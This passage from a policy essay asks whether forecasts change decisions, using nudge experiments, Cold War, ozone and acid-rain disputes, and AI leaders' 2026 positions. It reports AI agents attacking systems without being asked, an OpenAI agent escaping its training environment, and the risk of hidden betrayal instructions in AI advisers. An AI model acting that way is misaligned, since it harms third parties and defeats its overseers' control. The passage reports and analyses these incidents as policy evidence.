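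The strength of a trial's result did little to predict whether a city would use it. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) reports that cities even adopted 25% of the changes that had appeared to do harm. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a message that the city already sent, since someone would be sending that message again the next year anyway. DellaVigna and colleagues saw the same pattern with electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so money wasn't the obstacle. Academic experts and officials had expected cities to make more use of the evidence.

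This suggests that forecasters should attach their work to something a government already produces, such as a budget projection or a licence review. Someone would have to decide what to do with a separate report.

### How much do tax letters tell us about AI?

A mayor who sends reminder letters gains money, offends few people and gives up nothing she values. If the letters prove a mistake, she can stop the next year. No rival town gains an advantage if she delays sending them. Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly because they are cheap and not obviously sensitive, and warn that changed beliefs may lead less readily to changed policies in other cases.

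A slowdown in AI is different in almost all these respects. It would cost a great deal, companies would fight it, and a rival might not join in. The Brazilian result shows what evidence can do when values, risk appetite and strategy barely affect a decision, so it would be a mistake to expect a briefing on chip exports to have the same ten-percentage-point effect.

Some AI policies do look more like tax letters. A government might ask its agencies to report accidents with AI systems, or pay for better locks on laboratories that make synthetic DNA. Most people who worry about AI would support these measures, and many who don't would see little harm in them. An official may just not know which of them works.

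One large experiment with American state legislators concerned AI, but it did not measure their decisions. Schiff and Schiff began it in late 2021, when few people outside the field followed AI. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that they and a think tank emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained expert information, others told a story, and those sent to the comparison group described the think tank.

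*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) found that expert information raised legislative offices' engagement with an email about AI by 28%, and stories raised it by 34%. Legislators were thus willing to look at evidence on AI, at least while the subject was new. But stories drew them in about as well as expertise did, and engaging with an email doesn't mean a legislator will vote differently.

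*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) traces how American AI policymaking at first seemed bipartisan and then began to divide the parties. The Danish councillors would be a better guide to a party dispute than the Brazilian mayors, so the Danish evidence becomes more relevant as AI policy grows more partisan.

A better experiment would be to brief lawmakers on forecasts of what real AI bills would achieve, then record their positions on those bills. Adam Zelizer used a similar design in a Southern state legislature. As he explains in Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills chosen at random from a set of 16. He could then compare the positions of legislators he had briefed on a bill with those of colleagues he hadn't.

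### What has forecasting changed?

People who work on forecasting have been arguing about whether anyone can name a decision that a forecast changed. In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold for about a year, urged the effective altruism movement to stop funding forecasting.

He estimated that funders linked to the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He could point to results from other causes, such as hens out of cages and about 200,000 people saved by malaria charities, but he could find no decision that forecasting had demonstrably improved. He compared forecasters to cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who love a tool and go looking for a problem to solve with it. If forecasts were valuable, he argued, the money would go to teams answering important questions, but it went to platforms and software instead. He suspected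 that the movement keeps funding forecasting because its members enjoy it as a game.

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied with examples. He conceded that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI and that the impact had been "far from the dream" he had long had, but he said much of the institute's influence was confidential.

| Rosenberg's example | What he reported | Did a decision change? |
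|---|---|---|
| AI companies' rules on when more capable models need more safeguards | The institute worked with companies and believes it affected important decisions | Possibly, but the details are secret |
| American national security | Senior officials took an interest when the institute projected that AI could match top human forecasters in about a year | He names none |
| Coefficient Giving's call for better tests of AI | The institute's 2022 tournament partly inspired the call, which cites it | Yes, in part |
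| The Congressional Budget Office and other agencies | The institute gave presentations and stays in touch | He names none |
| The International AI Safety Report and major newspapers | They cite the institute's research | He names none |

Only the call for better tests clearly passes on the public evidence. The tournament's forecasters had expected AI to reach the top scores on most existing tests within a few years. They had also shown that progress on those tests wouldn't settle the larger disagreement about AI. Both were good reasons for a funder to want new tests. But the funder, Coefficient Giving, already favoured forecasting and has paid for some of the institute's work, so it was probably easier to persuade than a minister would be.

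The confidential cases could be the most important. Companies seldom publish their reasons for changing a safety rule, and a national security adviser can hardly announce whose forecast she relied on. Rosenberg says the institute shows its funders more than it can publish, but outsiders still can't tell which confidential meetings affected a decision.

Even a full account would have to show what would have happened without the institute. One reader objected that the companies' safety rules were poor and would probably have been just as poor without it, and worried that superforecasters' low estimates of the danger might have made the rules worse. The underestimates that Rosenberg conceded give that worry some support, because a company that relied on them could have prepared too late.

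Rosenberg thinks it is fairer to compare the institute with think tanks and publishers of public data, which also struggle to prove their influence. That is a reasonable defence of its budget. But the funders' theory of change is that leaders who see good forecasts will disagree less, which requires more than diffuse influence. Rosenberg gives no example of two opponents whose views moved closer together.

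One participant in the discussion, a researcher from a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, thought the vast majority of organisations interested in forecasting would do nothing substantial with it. She knew of no randomised trials of whether forecasts change decisions, but was working on one.

The two camps agree on one remedy, which is for researchers to start from questions policymakers care about. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute recommended this at a conference in June 2026, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2026). At the same session, Philip Tetlock, who identified the first superforecasters, said that the experts officials already listen to may not give them probabilities, because a famous expert who does so can at best do as well as everyone expects and may lose status if she is wrong.

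### Three disputes from history

Experiments last months, while large political disputes can last decades. In three such disputes, from the Cold War and after, evidence arrived while the dispute was still going on.

During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy accused President Eisenhower's government of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in long-range missiles, the so-called "missile gap." Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret spy planes, but he wouldn't reveal the photographs to win the argument.

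American satellites began to return film of Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and even this was too high.

Most of the estimators lowered their estimates, although Air Force intelligence kept to a larger number. The new Kennedy government also gave up the claim, and in October 1961 a senior defence official said publicly that the United States was ahead. Kennedy had already won the election, so the admission did him less political harm than it would have a year earlier. The American build-up continued anyway. The Air Force wanted still more missiles, and the satellites could not be used to determine how many the United States needed.

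The photographs were convincing because they showed missiles that already existed. No forecast of AI in 2030 can provide that kind of proof, though inspecting a rival's current AI systems might come closer.

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, argued for years that the evidence did not justify broad limits.

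In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Researchers soon found evidence that CFCs were the cause, and in March 1988 an international panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere too.

DuPont changed its position on CFCs twice. In 1986, before scientists had explained the Antarctic ozone loss, it began supporting international limits. In early March 1988 it still told three senators that the evidence didn't call for drastic cuts. Within three weeks, after the panel had reported, it promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

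The timing suggests that the panel's findings mattered, but DuPont's interests had also been changing. It feared that the United States alone would restrict CFCs, leaving foreign competitors free to sell them. It was also developing substitutes, which cost more and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. By 1988 many countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. No one can know whether DuPont would have given up a profitable product if it had no substitute in sight.

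In the 1980s Americans argued over whether power stations should have to cut the sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain. Much of it came from coal plants in the Midwest, while people in the Northeast and Canada complained of dying lakes. Midwestern electricity customers and coal miners would bear much of the cost of cleaner air elsewhere.

In 1980 Congress set up a ten-year research programme on acid rain, which cost roughly half a billion dollars. Its researchers found damage to some lakes and streams, and to red spruce on high mountains, but little sign of the widespread forest decline that many people had feared.

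Congress nevertheless voted in 1990 to cut emissions by 10 million tons a year from the 1980 level. President George H. W. Bush had promised action on acid rain in his campaign. In the Senate, a majority leader from Maine had replaced one from West Virginia, a coal state. The law also let power companies trade permits to pollute, which was expected to make the cut much cheaper.

People still disagree about how much the research contributed. Critics say the programme was expensive and came too late to matter, since its final assessment was published after the law had passed. Defenders reply that officials had been using its data and its scientists' advice for years, and that it helped make it possible to measure whether the law worked. Both can be right. The research may have improved the law's design without changing many votes, because the senators from Maine and West Virginia had different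 constituents to protect.

### Can more research prolong a dispute?

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies how governments use science, argued in 2004 that research can make an environmental controversy worse when the underlying conflict is about values.

Sarewitz argues that because nature is complex, a large research programme produces many true findings, and each side can choose the ones that suit its cause. Scientists in different fields also focus on different values. A plant geneticist may see a genetically modified crop as a controlled improvement, while an ecologist may think of what it could do to the surrounding fields. In Sarewitz's view, much of what people call scientific uncertainty is a clash between such ways of knowing, and further research may add to it. Politicians can put off a hard choice by calling for more studies, and opponents argue about data when they disagree over what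 to protect.

He concluded that people should first bring the conflict over values into the open and settle it through politics. They could then use science to help reach the goal they had chosen and to check their progress.

This could happen with AI. From a hundred good forecasts, one leader could cite a 20% chance of curing most cancers by 2035, and another could cite a 10% chance of losing control of AI by then. Both could keep quoting accurate figures for years. The Danish experiment with five sets of figures also gives this argument some support.

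The ozone dispute is the best evidence that research can change what officials do. Governments and companies with conflicting interests agreed to deep cuts in CFCs without first settling their differences over values, and new measurements kept leading them to cut further. Research also had to come before the politics, because no one could have held a view about protecting the ozone layer from CFCs until chemists discovered the threat.

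Sarewitz also drew on long-running controversies, such as climate change and nuclear waste. Evidence may have settled many other disputes so quickly that nobody thinks of them as controversies. The dispute over whether the United States or the Soviet Union had more missiles was largely over within about a year of the first satellite photographs.

A defender of Sarewitz could answer that ozone was an easy case, because industry had substitutes within reach and few voters cared which gas their refrigerators used. Anyone who makes this argument concedes that evidence can settle a high-stakes dispute if the remedy is cheap enough. The Montreal Protocol would have been much harder to sign if it had required people to give up their refrigerators. Forecasters who want leaders to act on warnings about AI may therefore need engineers to make safety measures cheaper.

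## Did AI leaders change position when the evidence changed?

In 2026 AI leaders received alarming new evidence while most of the remedies were still expensive. The rival explanations for the disputes predict different responses, so their behaviour is a rough test of those explanations. The test is only rough because we can't observe how the leaders would have behaved without the new evidence.

If the disputes are mainly factual, leaders who saw the same evidence should have moved towards the same policies. If the disputes come from different values or tolerance for risk, leaders should have grown more worried but still wanted different policies. If the disputes are strategic, leaders should have supported limits that also bind their rivals and resisted limits on themselves alone.

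These predictions overlap. When Ada and Ben led rival countries and their shared estimate of the risk rose from 3% to 20%, each became willing to slow down if the other did. New evidence can therefore lead even purely strategic leaders to call for joint limits, and they then appear to have settled a factual dispute. A leader's unilateral concessions are better evidence of his beliefs than the limits he proposes for everyone.

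### The new evidence

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind that September. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, because AI systems increasingly helped to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several American government sites. By the end of November, AI had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*,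 says the proof threw mathematicians into disarray.

The intrusions are the firmer evidence, because outside investigators examined the July attack. Amodei relies largely on OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements about themselves to support the claim that AI is speeding up its own development.

| Leader | Earlier position | Position by early December 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A pause made little sense in 2023; build carefully while competing | Slow down, with a law that binds all leading companies | AI is speeding up its own development, and the July attack could have been far worse with more capable agents |
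| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Loves "technological acceleration" | Limit how far AI may exceed people | AI far beyond people's understanding may be beyond their control |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause | Supports Amodei's proposal | Agrees with Amodei |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Proposed a standards body in July to test the most advanced models | Google has kept releasing models | Using AI safely |
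| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Committed Meta in August to models that anyone can download and modify | Each company should set its own safe pace | Companies already have good reasons to be careful |
| Donald Trump | Dismissed calls for regulation | Accepts "reasonable" rules but opposes "globalist" ones | Rules must not destroy the value of AI |
| Chinese government | Agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Wants the two countries to coordinate so that AI stays under human control | Preventing security risks |

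### Amodei and Altman

Amodei changed his mind about the value of a pause as well as the size of the danger. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The AI systems of that year were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's systems, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

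In Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, this means a higher estimate of how fast research makes AI safer, which can justify waiting when it wasn't justified before. In 2023, a forecast of when safety research would become productive might therefore have affected Amodei's policy more than a better estimate of p(doom), which might have had little effect.

Anthropic also acted before any law required it to. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safeguards still fall short. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and similar work, and more than 100 others are following. The company is also testing a rule that bars a new frontier model from helping to improve its successors for the model's first 14 days.

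Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. But smaller experiments continued, and Anthropic had released two frontier models earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. At the start of that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's claim that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, Anthropic could lose six weeks and still be moving faster than before.

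Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every leading company, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying out. The strategic explanation predicts something like this, because a company can wait much longer without falling behind if its competitors must wait too, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic accepts any delay when its competitors don't have to.

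Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules for leading laboratories would let those laboratories write the rules and keep newcomers out. If that were Amodei's aim, he would probably want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected companies from lawsuits. He opposes both, and Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI, quotes those passages with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz is more doubtful about Anthropic's plan to lead the industry and set a good example, which he thinks also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence.

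OpenAI gave up the most in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that one of the company's agents had escaped from the closed environment where it was training. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The strategic explanation does not predict that OpenAI would pause when no rival had to.

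OpenAI had more to lose than anyone else from another intrusion by its own agents, though, so it might have paused even if it cared only about lawsuits and customers. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI took the chance of further incidents seriously, but much weaker evidence that it feared a catastrophe for humanity.

Altman's words are a little more informative than most because they go against his inclinations. In the post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reproduces, he says that limiting superintelligence is "not a natural position for me to be excited about". But he and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a company didn't comply. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.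 Mowshowitz also reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models by late November.

OpenAI did publish one commercially sensitive measure, its own results on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It suggested using perplexity to measure progress. It also complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards. Ada and Ben had the same problem when their shared forecast was 20%.

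Both men may also have been following their employees. In July, 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei used the same phrase for his plan in September. Amodei writes that other employers usually become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits turn them down and tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. A company head could therefore slow down to keep good engineers without revising his view of the danger. But that would not explain why so many employees were worried.

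### Zuckerberg, Musk and Hassabis

Zuckerberg had the same evidence and rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote in September that every laboratory already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). But he takes one of Amodei's worries seriously, since he wants companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

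His argument depends partly on the factual claim that fear of lawsuits and self-interest will make companies careful enough. The July attack is evidence against that claim, because OpenAI had the same reasons to be careful. Amodei worries that by some time between March and September 2027, a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he and Zuckerberg each gave a probability that agents would be able to do this by then, people could see how much of their dispute is about how great the danger is.

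Meta delayed its Muse assistant for several months to make it secure, which shows that a company can be careful without an agreement. Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta did this without first asking everyone else to delay. But Muse manages people's schedules and shopping, and Meta would lose customers if it were unsafe. Self-interest is a much less reliable protection against a worldwide catastrophe, because the company that caused it would bear only a small part of the harm.

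Zuckerberg doesn't want a deal that binds everyone, though a company that feels trapped in a race should welcome one, perhaps because it would hurt Meta. *Mark Zuckerberg affirme que Meta a atteint le niveau* reports that Meta spent over a year rebuilding its AI research before announcing in the autumn that it had reached the frontier, and that it published no benchmark results to support the claim. An earlier slowdown might have left Meta behind. Zuckerberg's advice to concentrate on users also suits the company, whose assistant had 6.6 million downloads and 1.8 million daily users by October, according to Portfolio's *Kimondta a techóriás vezére* (2026).

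He may also sincerely value giving everyone access to powerful AI, which is Meta's stated aim. Someone with that value, someone who trusted companies to be careful, and someone who only wanted to catch up could all have acted as he did. His public record doesn't show which reason matters most to him.

Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and called for a ban on superintelligence. Wang still leads the division trying to build superintelligence, and he defended Meta's safety decisions after users questioned his role, according to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026).

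Ansari and Wang seem to agree about the danger but draw opposite conclusions from it. Differences in values, differences in risk tolerance, or Wang's position in a competing company could each explain this. Or Wang may expect Meta to stop long before its AI is 1,000 times smarter than people, in which case the two also disagree about what will happen.

Musk's support for Amodei is a poor test of whether new evidence changes AI leaders' positions. Musk had already asked for a pause in 2023, when Amodei thought it pointless, and he launched an AI company the same year. Agreeing with Amodei in public also did not commit him to any delay.

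Hassabis's proposal came too early to be a response to the July attack. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) links to a 14 July article about the proposal, and OpenAI's technical report says that Hugging Face, whose systems the agents broke into, disclosed the attack on 16 July. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November, although a Google employee had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing models, so Google's releases don't show that it was less worried than they were.

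### Trump and Xi

Trump also changed position, though mostly in what he said. According to Siegler, the White House was already planning in August to vet advanced models before their release. A month later, when the attack was public, Trump still dismissed calls for regulation. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump said in November that he and Xi Jinping "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", but ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

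That condition fits a difference in values or appetite for risk, since Trump puts great weight on the wealth that strict rules might cost. But he also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his government's term for AI, "super intelligence". If he believes this, he has a strategic reason to avoid any limit that might let China catch up. The belief is a prediction about what second place would be worth, and Fearon doubts that it holds for countries with nuclear weapons. All three reasons would lead Trump to oppose strict rules, so we can't tell from his opposition which one he would give up last.

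The White House accord that six companies signed in September required little of them. *'Robust Internal Control'*, an NDTV Profit report on the signing, lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown, but Meta could still sign the accord within two weeks because it did not require the company to slow down.

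The same month, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials had not yet settled the channel's details, Veja reports.

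After that meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and neither country has to develop AI more slowly to comply with it. It may not restrain armies much either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI's advice.

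Three days before the meeting, the American government took the more expensive step of further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against Chinese models. The government is restricting its rival while opposing international limits on itself, as the strategic explanation predicts.

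Xi's position is harder to interpret. He asked for more coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, and two years earlier had accepted human control over nuclear decisions. This could reflect a lasting worry about AI. It could also be a way for the country in second place to look responsible while giving up little, since he did not offer to slow Chinese development.

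### Other reasons to change position

The leaders were under other pressures in the same months. *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that by the end of November, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX were defendants in a lawsuit that aims to stop AI development. The suit threatens both Altman's and Zuckerberg's companies, so it alone can't explain why Altman came to support shared limits and Zuckerberg did not. OpenAI's legal exposure from its own agents' intrusions better explains its September pause.

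Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. Announcing it before the sale might have lowered the share price and reduced the amount Anthropic raised. But the company had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against profit, and Amodei had called for a slowdown two months before the sale.

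Caution may be good for business. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors apparently didn't think it was very damaging. But one day's trading after an unsettled first week is weak evidence, especially as the same essay described how quickly Anthropic was replacing other companies' software with its own.

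Public opinion is another possible cause. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes an observer who thinks voters showed they were "unhappy about AI". A company that expects Congress to pass a law has good reason to propose one it can accept. The election could therefore help explain the timing of the November proposals and Trump's milder language. It explains the September pause and Amodei's first essay less well because both came before the vote, although the leaders could have seen the public mood changing.

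Even with these allowances, OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay are the best evidence that new facts changed what leaders did. But the leaders seem to have responded to events more than to forecasts. Amodei had expected powerful AI for years, but he called for a slowdown only after he saw agents attack another company and AI begin to speed up his own company's research. A forecast of the same events in 2025 might not have had the same effect on him or Altman.

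Anthropic must decide in January 2027 whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. If it waits longer while Google and OpenAI go ahead, fear of falling behind can't be its main motive. The new Congress could provide another test by voting on a law that binds every leading company. Such a law would remove the objection of leaders who had resisted limits only because their American rivals might ignore them, but those who still feared China, wanted faster progress or thought the danger was small would have reason to oppose it.

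## Can forecasts help leaders who want different things?

Leaders who fear China or want faster growth may never agree with those who want a slowdown, but a forecast could still help each of them get more of what they want. The funders' theory of change relies on shared beliefs to make disputes smaller. Even without agreeing about what matters, leaders might also take good advice for selfish reasons or make deals with opponents that suit both sides.

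### Advice that serves the leader

In Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (2024), an interview for 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, who supplied many of Forethought's ideas about AI advisers, argued that leaders have selfish reasons to use such advisers. He expects heads of government to trust AI systems that their own allies have built or audited. A president could ask such a system which policies would help her win the next election, and Shulman thinks the policies it named would often be good for the country.

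Shulman's main example is COVID-19. Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election. Shulman thinks an adviser devoted only to Trump's re-election would have recommended spending at least ten times as much on Operation Warp Speed, which paid for vaccines in advance. It would also have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, and shown which officials and rules were holding them up. In Wuhan, local officials could have reported the outbreak without fearing for their careers, because they would have been following advice their superiors trusted.

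Making an AI's advice public would put more pressure on leaders to follow it. An official who buys a useless vaccine may lose her job, but voters rarely blame her for the lives that a quicker decision would have saved. If everyone could see that a reliable AI had recommended buying, waiting would be harder to defend than buying. A summary of the episode, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, compares this to journalism. A reporter who invents an interview gets fired, but one who selects facts to suit her opinions usually doesn't, because people don't agree on how much selection is too much. Trusted advice could give officials a clear standard, like the rule against inventing interviews.

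Forecasts could help these leaders only if the AI making them had proved reliable on the kind of question they disagree about. In early 2020, an adviser could have had a long record of forecasting elections and inflation but hardly any record on new pandemics. Today's automated forecasters have a good record on questions that resolve within months, but nobody has a record of predicting what would follow an AI slowdown.

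Voters also have to care whether leaders follow good advice. Shulman thinks a small minority would be enough. If 5% of voters switched parties because a president had ignored good advice, the margin between the two parties would move by ten points. But he concedes that people like news that flatters their opinions, and that some might ask an AI to protect their beliefs from contrary evidence. His best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding, though he thinks AI could also make it much worse. The Danish councillors misread simple tables when the figures favoured the other side, and voters could misread published advice in the same way.

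The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the harder problem that Trump's opponents in 2020 could have asked their own advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the vote. Shulman replied that most people would find this horrible, so it would help them only if voters didn't notice. The same conflict could arise over AI. If racing wins votes, an honest adviser whose job is to get Ada re-elected will tell her to race. Publishing a forecast of the danger might change voters' minds, which would give Ada a reason to keep it secret.

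Shulman's argument is also weaker when applied to rival countries. He hopes that computer scientists on the left and the right will each train an AI to predict accurately and get the same answers, just as scientists of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived. But a country that is behind in AI can't build an equally good adviser to check the leading country's, and the leading country won't want to hand over its best system. Even if it did, the other country couldn't rule out a hidden instruction that would make the AI betray its user, because nobody can yet reliably find one.

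### What would follow from each policy?

A leader choosing between policies needs conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if she adopts a particular policy. Leaders who want different things can use these forecasts to find an option that both sides prefer to the present course, even if it isn't everyone's first choice.

Suppose Ada and Ben have their original thresholds of 5% and 25%, and their country is pushing on. Both agree that pushing on carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. It is worth −1 to Ada and 0.6 to Ben. A forecaster estimates that compulsory tests would preserve 80% of the gain and cut the risk to 4.5%. Pushing on with the tests would be worth about −0.09 to Ada and 0.63 to Ben. Ada would still rather slow down, which is worth zero, but both prefer the tests to the current policy. If the tests cut the risk only to 6%, Ben would prefer to continue without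 them. Whether the two can agree on the tests therefore depends on a forecast of how well the tests work, even though their values stay the same.

Researchers have made forecasts of this kind about biological risks. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

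| Condition | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies have strong safeguards and the law makes DNA suppliers screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

If these figures are right, the safeguards and screening would save at least 850 lives a year on average once AI had made influenza that easy to produce. A minister who cares mainly about economic growth could compare this with what the measures cost, without deciding what she thinks about superintelligence.

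The last two rows assume the same AI abilities, so the difference between them reflects only the safeguards and screening. The 2023 study's question about compulsory testing did not hold AI abilities constant.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that a model available in April 2025 could already do it. This serious mistake about timing doesn't show that the conditional estimates were wrong, and a government that had prepared for either date could still have used them.

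Conditional forecasts may also be easier to agree on than p(doom). Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. Participants thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a large human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. After they saw the first trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the biological risk moved notably closer together. The participants in the eight-week debate about extinction had no such trial to consult.

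AI systems can now make some conditional forecasts themselves. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave them researchers' plans for economic studies and asked what the studies would find. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions without internet access, drawn from 21 papers whose results appeared after its training data ended. Half of its estimates were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect (a standard deviation measures how much results vary from person to person). When the estimate was simply the average effect from the other papers, half were within 0.082. The model was also fairly good at recognising which effects were hard to predict.

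This is encouraging for policies that resemble the ones in the studies. Nearly all of Vivalt's sample came from randomised trials, in which a comparison group shows what would have happened without the policy. A national slowdown has no comparison group, and it may also change what rivals do. Forecasters will probably earn trust on safety training or incident reporting long before they do on chip exports.

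Opponents who trusted the forecasts could use AI to look for a deal. 80,000 Hours suggests tools that would simulate thousands of hours of negotiation and try out a vast number of agreements before proposing one. It also warns that a group could use such tools to gain an advantage over people without them, so both sides would need access.

### Agreeing now to act later

People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains such agreements in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or government promises to have certain protections in place if an AI gains a stated ability, and to delay the AI if those protections aren't ready.

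Karnofsky's main example is an AI that could guide someone without expert knowledge through making a weapon of mass destruction. The ability might count as present if a malicious person with a college education, $50,000 and six months would have more than a 10% chance of success. The company would then have to make sure that determined users couldn't get this help and that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the model. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) later proposed six abilities that might deserve such promises.

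Karnofsky calls the arrangement a possible compromise between people who expect the danger soon and people who expect it late or never. The first group expects the arrangement to bring important protections before long, while the second expects it to involve little more than running tests.

An example with invented numbers shows why both sides might sign. Ada has the votes to pass a strict licensing law, from which she would gain 2 and Ben would lose 2. She offers to drop it in return for Ben's promise to pause development if evaluators find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. Ada would gain 30 from a pause, and Ben would lose 10. Ben sees a 5% chance of the finding, so he expects to lose 0.5 on average from the promise and avoid losing 2 from the law. Ada sees a 60% chance, so she expects to gain 18 from the promise and give up 2 by dropping the law. Both sign because each expects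 to be better off.

A forecast that both trust can upset this bargain.

| Chance of the finding | Value of the deal to Ada | Value of the deal to Ben | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada believes 60%, Ben believes 5% | 16 | 1.5 | Both sign |
| Both believe 5% | −0.5 | 1.5 | Ada refuses |
| Both believe 10% | 1 | 1 | Both sign |
| Both believe 60% | 16 | −4 | Ben refuses |

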